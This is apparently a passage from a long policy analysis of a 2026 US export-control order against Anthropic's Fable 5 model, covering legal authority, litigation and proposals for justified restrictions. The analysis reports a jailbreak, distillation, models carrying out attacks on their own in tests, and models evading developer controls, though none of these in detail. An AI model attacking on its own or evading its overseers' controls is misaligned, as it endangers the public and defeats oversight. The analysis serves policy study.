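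MacCarthy suggests testing all models, American and Chinese, against the same standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control. Companies that host open models would have to make sure foreign ones had passed. A test might miss a hidden flaw, so the government could still have grounds for stricter rules in a power station or a military network. But if it barred Chinese models that had passed from ordinary commercial work, the more likely reason would be to protect their American competitors.

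## Did existing US law allow the June 2026 restriction?

No federal law gave officials authority over AI releases as such, so in June they used a law written mainly for goods and technical information that leave the country. No court has decided whether that law covers what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered. The law gives good support for keeping a model's weights from foreign nationals, but much weaker support for stopping them from using a model that stays on American servers.

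### The "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. The items can be goods, software or "technology", which in export law means technical information. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations.

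BIS usually puts an item on a public control list and specifies which destinations require a licence. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The letters normally concern particular foreign customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and they often precede a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

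The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the procedure to a House committee in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said they did not have to approve an "is informed" letter. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global reported that when members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

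According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick cited both a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries and a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He could not easily have used the control list. The Biden administration had created a category for AI model weights in January 2025, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing it. BIS formally removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

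### Whether using a model online is an export

Lutnick's order covered sending the models out of the United States and "releasing" them to a foreign national anywhere. A release inside the country can be a "deemed export". For example, if a company in Seattle shows controlled technical drawings to a Canadian engineer, that counts as an export to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not considered foreign nationals for this purpose.

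Export law is hard to apply to online use of a model because the model's weights stay where they are. What crosses borders is "access to capability rather than possession of technology" (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security has not treated cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). American export law has therefore generally let data centres rent out computing power to Chinese companies that could not legally buy the chips.

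Freshfields notes, however, that remote access to controlled technology can itself be an export. For example, an engineer in Shanghai who opens a controlled blueprint on an American server has received the blueprint, even though the server never moved. The legal question is whether someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives the model in the same way.

According to Harvard Law Review, treating the exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the underlying technology. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal its technology, and possible access to technology is not enough. Fable 5's answers reveal almost nothing about how the model works.

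Some of Anthropic's foreign employees are in a different position because they work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights. But a control limited to weights would not have restricted public use of Fable 5, and officials were worried that the public might misuse it. It might also have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

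Commerce took the broader view. When Lutnick eased the order on June 26, he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 to reach the listed organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports". If that view is right, customers can become exporters too. An American company whose sales software passes a foreign employee's request to a restricted model might need a licence, even if the employee never logs in to the model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such connections, including software that automatically switches to the newest model. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban to say it might collect data on citizenship and nationality.

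### Copying the model and controlling its answers

The government has two good replies. One is that access to a model gives away the technology if a rival can reproduce much of what the model can do by training another model on enough of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of training models this way, which is called distillation.

Harvard Law Review argues that distillation should not turn a chatbot's answers into a release of the model. It compares distillation to reconstructing a program's readable source code from its object code, the almost unreadable form that a computer runs. Both are laborious ways of copying. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code, but the regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

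The comparison is most useful to foreign users inside the United States, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. But distillation also takes many queries, so it is a poor reason to ban someone who sends ten prompts, though it is a reason to restrict suspicious accounts that send millions.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which treats Fable 5's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If hacking software is a controlled item and a user abroad gets instructions for building it from Fable 5, the answer may be controlled technology that Anthropic has exported, even though the model's weights stayed in the country.

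The restriction's legal weakness is that Lutnick required a licence for the models, not for particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help anyone make. Most of what Fable 5 produces has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. A court would then have to resolve the dispute over how much the jailbreak reported by Amazon's researchers actually let users obtain.

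Some export lawyers accept that precaution. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the conservative choice is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. This argument assumes that there was an export to stop. Loveless calls it persuasive but leaves open how serious a flaw must be and what chance a company should have to respond.

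### Military-intelligence users and everyone else

Even if answering a prompt is an export, Lutnick still needed grounds for requiring a licence. His letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation applies to a defined set of countries that also includes Venezuela, but the order applied to everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, including people from Britain, Canada and Japan.

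The government could defend the wider scope by citing the risk of diversion, in which an item sold to an acceptable customer ends up with a forbidden one. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in another country, and the online service may never find out. But this risk does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. The officer could also use an American front company, which the order did not bar from using the models.

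Lutnick gave no facts showing which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked him for those facts in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology.

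Kessler answered only part of that question in his July testimony. He described the procedure for "is informed" letters, so his answer may be enough if the military-intelligence regulation supports the order by itself. If the order depended on the emerging-technology section, the government would also have to explain why that section's process did not apply.

### Published software and free speech

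The export regulations do not apply to software that has been widely disseminated. Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception, according to Harvard Law Review. The exception protects the freedom to share and receive information, a value that comes from the First Amendment.

Almost anyone could use Fable 5, but users could not download it. A challenger could not easily argue both that using the service reveals none of the model's technology and that the service has published the model. The publication exception applies more clearly to an open-weight model, which anyone can copy. It would be little help in a challenge over Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

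The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, has a similar exception for "informational materials" such as books and films. Lutnick instead relied on the 2018 act, which has no such exception.

The government might have had a stronger case for controlling online services under the emergency law, since the Treasury already uses it to ban providing certain cloud services to Russia. But a chatbot's answers are arguably informational materials, which that law exempts. Harvard Law Review concludes that the legal basis for this approach would have been even weaker. An existing emergency order on information technology would not have helped much either, because it was designed for imports.

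The First Amendment applies whichever statute the government uses. A critic can object that the June order blocked translations and history essays along with exploit code, although officials were worried only about the code. The government can reply that it was controlling a dangerous tool, regardless of what it wrote. That reply would be more convincing if the order had been limited to hacking.

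### The remote access bill

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This definition seems to cover foreign users of Fable 5 whether they are inside or outside the United States.

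It is hard to see why so many members voted to give BIS this power if it already had it. During the debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items". The Senate sponsors said that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

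The vote is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency may already have, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority. One chamber's vote in 2026 also cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018. The members mostly discussed Chinese companies renting American chips, not people using chatbots. Still, the bill is some evidence against the government's position, because its supporters wanted tougher controls and had no reason to understate BIS's existing powers.

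The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took another approach to rented chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS thus controls remote use by controlling hardware shipments, but it could not control the users of an online model this way because they receive no shipment.

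### *Legion Legaltech v. United States*

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion Legaltech, sued in federal court in Washington, DC, on June 23. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime, The Next Web (2026) reported.

Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to building and running its platform. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion has staff in Canada and said their loss of access had significantly affected its business.

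Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so the court never ruled on any of these arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal is not evidence that the order was lawful, because federal courts generally decide only live disputes and Legion could already use the model again. An order that lasts 18 days is likely to end before a judge can rule on it, though Lutnick kept the right to reimpose this one.

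### Why legality does not settle the argument

A court could have upheld the whole order without deciding whether Fable 5 could help anyone cause a catastrophe. It would have had to find that answering a prompt can be an export and that Commerce had sufficient grounds to fear use by foreign military intelligence. The regulation could properly target an intelligence service that used the model to sort stolen documents, even if that put no one's life in danger. The order would not cover an American criminal planning to poison a city's water.

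Lutnick also did not have to show that Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models he did not restrict, or that the order would prevent more harm than it caused. The House members asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. The argument from catastrophic risk depends on the answers to questions like these, but Lutnick could impose the licence requirement without publishing any answers.

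Officials can also use the power as leverage. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part in the voluntary review set up by the June 2 executive order, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". So a company could face a restriction for skipping a voluntary review, even if its model was not dangerous.

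A ruling against the government would not have shown how dangerous Fable 5 was, either. If the model could have helped someone black out a city, that danger would have remained even if Lutnick had relied on the wrong statute.

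## Under what rules would a restriction be justified?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could restrict Fable 5 without saying how dangerous it was, what evidence he had, or what Anthropic had to do to get the model back online. A rule written to prevent catastrophes would require officials to answer those questions. Most of what such a rule should include follows from the basic test, which compares the loss a restriction prevents with the loss it causes.

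### Seven conditions

Officials need to define how much harm counts as a catastrophe before they can use that danger to justify a restriction. They also need evidence that the model adds to the risk by giving attackers something they can't get from other models and tools. Because a restriction can also block useful work and weaken defences, it should be no broader than the danger requires.

Treating similar models equally makes a restriction fairer and also affects whether it works. If three companies offer equally capable models and the government restricts one, attackers can move to the other two. Officials who leave a similar model unrestricted should be able to point to a relevant difference, such as better safeguards.

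The rule needs independent review because officials often keep their evidence secret and may have other aims. It needs a time limit because a model adds less risk as rivals catch up. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, restricting the American one achieves little, and an expiry date makes officials check whether the order is still useful. The rule also needs to state the terms for lifting an order, so that the developer knows what to fix and officials find it harder to keep adding demands.

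### Where to draw the line

Anthropic proposed a definition of catastrophic harm in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block only models that could kill or seriously injure about 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. TechSpot mocked these thresholds for implying that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would not be a problem.

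The joke reflects a complaint that such a threshold lets companies put a price on lives. A company that profits from releasing a model would help decide how many people it must endanger before the government can step in. Dividing $1 billion by 50 casualties gives $20 million per casualty.

Any rule needs a threshold, because almost any general-purpose tool could contribute to one death, and without a threshold officials could block whatever they liked. A company whose model caused 49 deaths could still face lawsuits and prosecution, because the threshold only limits when the government can block a release. The wording of Anthropic's threshold, including its figures, mirrors California law. But an elected legislature should make the final choice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise argues that decisions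 about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

More seriously, a threshold based on what a model *could* do leaves out probability. A one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1,000, while a one-in-ten chance of $900 million in damage is an expected loss of $90 million. Read literally, the threshold would let officials block a model that posed the first risk but not one that posed the second. A law should therefore also require some minimum likelihood. It should also specify whether separate losses add up, because 10,000 ransomware attacks costing $200,000 each would do $2 billion in damage without any single attack coming near the threshold.

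### Who has to prove what

Under a licensing system, a developer must get approval before releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would work this way. Anthropic's draft would instead put the burden on the Commerce Department, which would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington.

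Neither the developer nor the government can reasonably carry the whole burden of proof. A developer cannot prove that nobody will ever find a universal jailbreak. More generally, Amodei wrote in a November essay that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government cannot show that a model is dangerous without access to the model, its safeguards and records of its use, all of which the developer holds.

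It would be fairer for the developer to produce the evidence and for the government to justify the restriction. Senators discussed part of this in September, when they considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Developers can meet that demand because they would have to prove that they took precautions, not that their models pose no danger. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) would add mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models. Open weights can't be recalled, so there is a good case for making the developer justify the release itself.

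How sure the government should be depends on the restriction. Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *A* the loss that the restriction avoids if it is, and *C* the restriction's cost. The restriction is worthwhile if *q* × *A* > *C*, or

*q* > *C* / *A*.

In the earlier invented example, 18 days offline cost $60 million, so three days would cost $10 million. If those three days would avoid a $100 million loss from a dangerous model, officials need to be only 10% sure that the model is dangerous. Keeping it offline for another 177 days would cost $590 million. If that avoided a further $700 million in losses, they would need to be 84% sure that it is dangerous. Weak evidence can therefore justify a pause of a few days, but a six-month ban needs much stronger evidence.

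### Acting first and proving later

Officials are justified in acting before the proof is complete if the harm could occur before a hearing. Anthropic's example of the most severe kind of jailbreak would be one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Officials would need to respond within hours. Anthropic's draft bill gives outside evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report a dangerous finding, and a judge would then have to decide. That process would be too slow unless the judge could issue an emergency order.

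Temporary restraining orders in American courts are a suitable precedent for emergency restrictions on AI models. A federal judge can sometimes issue one without hearing the other side, but an order issued that way normally expires within 14 days. Officials could likewise restrict a model on incomplete evidence, and the restriction would lapse unless they then persuaded a judge to keep it in place. They should also need new evidence to issue it again, or they could make a two-week restriction permanent by repeatedly renewing it.

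A 14-day limit on the June order would have run out on June 26. Officials eased the controls on Mythos 5 that day but kept the ban on Fable 5 until June 30. To keep the ban that long under such a rule, they would have had to show a judge what the jailbreak let people do. On June 12 they could plausibly have said they needed a few days to compare Fable 5 with other models, but two weeks later that would have been a poor excuse.

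### A common scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic might have settled the June dispute sooner if they had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with other companies, and the public evidence suggests that the technique in Amazon's report would score low on at least two of its four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | The June technique |
|---|---|---|---|
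| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or methods | Low, by Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Unclear |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to obtain | It is widely known and available online | Probably low, since the report was not public |

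Sacks and Anthropic argued over whether the jailbreak was "minor". With the scale, they would have had to argue about capability gain instead, which testers can check by giving the same tasks to other models. Officials who thought Fable 5 could do more on harder tasks could have named those tasks and tested it on them.

The result would depend on how assessors combined the scores. Suppose they rated each of the four criteria from 0 to 3 and added up the ratings. A well-known, easy, broad jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability would score 9 out of 12. One that gave experts a powerful new capability but was narrow, difficult and little known might score only 6. Assessors should therefore look at capability gain first, and treat a jailbreak that adds no capability as minor, whatever its other scores.

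Even an agreed score would not have told Lutnick whether to restrict the model. Anthropic proposed the scale to guide developers' responses, and for the most severe jailbreaks it promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity. A government would still have to decide which scores justify a restriction. It would also need independent assessors, because developers have an interest in low scores. And the scale measures what outsiders can get out of a model, so it would not have caught the attacks that models carried out on their own during the summer's tests.

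### Voluntary review and the White House accord

On June 2, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models, each lasting up to 30 days. The limit applies to the reviews, so it would not have shortened an export control. On August 4 the White House met leading AI companies to settle how the reviews would work. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), they agreed on a voluntary framework, but smaller developers were unhappy that they could not see it. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that there was no plan to publish the details.

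Outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike if the rules are secret. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a joint letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Trump to release the White House AI framework. Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them, but they could still publish the level of danger that leads to a restriction.

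On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord contained safety promises but no dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). In December the companies agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

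The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Outside auditors could supply useful evidence, but each company hires its own. The task force that oversees the accord is not independent of the government, since its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

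### Rules with legal force

Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test developers and their models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as they remained independent. A judge would decide whether to block a model, and no other department could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. These rules would protect developers well against an official with a grudge, provided that Congress also stopped Commerce from using export controls to bypass the judge, but would protect the public less well if evaluators were lenient with the companies that paid them.

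*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November proposal, would deal with that problem by placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would check models while companies were still building them. Within six months, federal agencies would publish hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards required for greater dangers. But the proposal includes no power to block a release, so it is unclear what would happen if a company released a model without the required safeguards. Its proposed liability rules mainly concern military and intelligence uses.

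Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold applies to every developer and is fairly easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the harm a model could do. The Commission still has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

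| Design | Who examines the model | Who can block a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order and August framework | Government testers | Nobody | Unpublished criteria |
| September 29 accord | Company teams and auditors they hire | Nobody | No penalties, and only six companies |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A threshold without a probability |
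| November framework | Federal examiners inside companies | Nobody | No stated response if a company launches anyway |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The European Commission | Covers only the European market |

California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure. Since January, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, The Paypers reported in November. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

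*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 responds to a dilemma: lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore makes companies disclose evidence that can guide later rules. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting the company. Still, disclosure is useful only if companies recognise warning signs, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a small company could release a very capable model.

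Congress has not yet made safety reviews mandatory. On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 without a vote. Any senator can block such an attempt by objecting, and Ted Cruz did (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Another Senate draft would have let Washington block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to keep stronger state laws and make independent audits mandatory.

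Hashim and colleagues describe three more recent bills that would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. They consider the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, so officials could halt a model before most of the standards for judging it were in force. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it could grow about fourteenfold over those 18 months.

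### Narrower measures

A full block is the simplest restriction to enforce, but it is often not the best one. In the earlier invented case, a catastrophe would cost $300 billion. A full block would avoid $90 million in expected losses, after accounting for attackers who switch to substitutes. It would also cost $20 million in lost defence and $60 million in other harm, for a net gain of $10 million. If the government instead allowed access only to customers the developer had checked, more attackers would get through, and the restriction would avoid only 80% as much loss, or $72 million. But it would cost just $2 million in lost defence and $30 million in other harm, so the net gain would be $40 million, four times that of a full block.

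Staged access works well when the danger is cyberattack, because defenders can use a model to repair software before attackers can use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments and companies to give defenders advanced AI during what may be a brief advantage. But whoever chooses which companies get early access also decides which ones get ahead, as Sam Altman complained when the government was choosing customers for GPT-5.6. Published criteria for early access, and a date for wider access, would leave less room for favouritism.

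Identity checks let a developer keep a model widely available while limiting its most dangerous functions to verified users. Microsoft proposes checks that become stricter as the risk rises, like those banks make on their customers. A criminal can still steal an account or set up a front company, and honest users lose some privacy. But checking who someone is and why they need a hacking tool addresses the danger better than checking their nationality, since an American criminal would pass a nationality check.

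Monitoring inconveniences ordinary users the least because it doesn't block their requests. It can reveal an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests, and it lets the developer cut off the attacker. However, it may detect the attack only after the model has given useful help. That delay is tolerable if the harm takes many steps, but monitoring is a poor safeguard if a single answer could supply the missing step in making a biological weapon.

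All three measures assume that the developer runs the model on its own servers, so they offer little protection once the weights are public. Identity checks also don't help much if the model itself attacks people without instructions. A full block is easiest to defend in those cases, or when testers find a universal jailbreak that unlocks abilities no other model offers and the developer cannot fix it quickly. In June officials had not shown that any of these conditions applied to Fable 5. They could have asked Anthropic to temporarily limit the model to customers it could identify, and to block more security requests while the company trained the new classifier.

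### Whether one country's rules can suffice

The United States can order its own companies to withhold a model from everyone, but most countries can only keep a foreign model off their own markets. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A British ban on an American model would not stop someone abroad from using it to attack a British hospital.

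Even an American restriction mostly gives people time to prepare. If IAPS's estimate is right, the United States has at most seven or eight months before a Chinese company can match a restricted model, and less if another American company is close behind. That may be long enough to repair important software, but probably not to build defences against biological weapons.

A restriction that no country would want to impose alone could be worthwhile if countries agreed to impose it together. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries each have an equally dangerous model, and that each country expects to lose $100 million if either model is available. Blocking a model costs its country $60 million. A country that acts alone pays $60 million and prevents almost nothing, but if both act, each gains $40 million overall. A country would then benefit from breaking the agreement only if doing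 so won it more than $40 million of business. The market for frontier models is large enough to make that a considerable temptation, so the countries would need a way to punish violations.

Governments that agreed to restrict releases could at least detect a breach. A public release is visible to everyone, whereas inspectors would need access to data centres to find a secret training run. But an agreement limited to releases would not cover what companies do with their models internally, where many of the dangers of loss of control arise.

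Governments could start by sharing tests and a scale for rating jailbreaks, which would require less agreement than a joint ban. One country could then rely on another's results and hold foreign models to the same standard as its own. Microsoft wants countries to align their testing and prepare together for severe cross-border incidents. The British committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.
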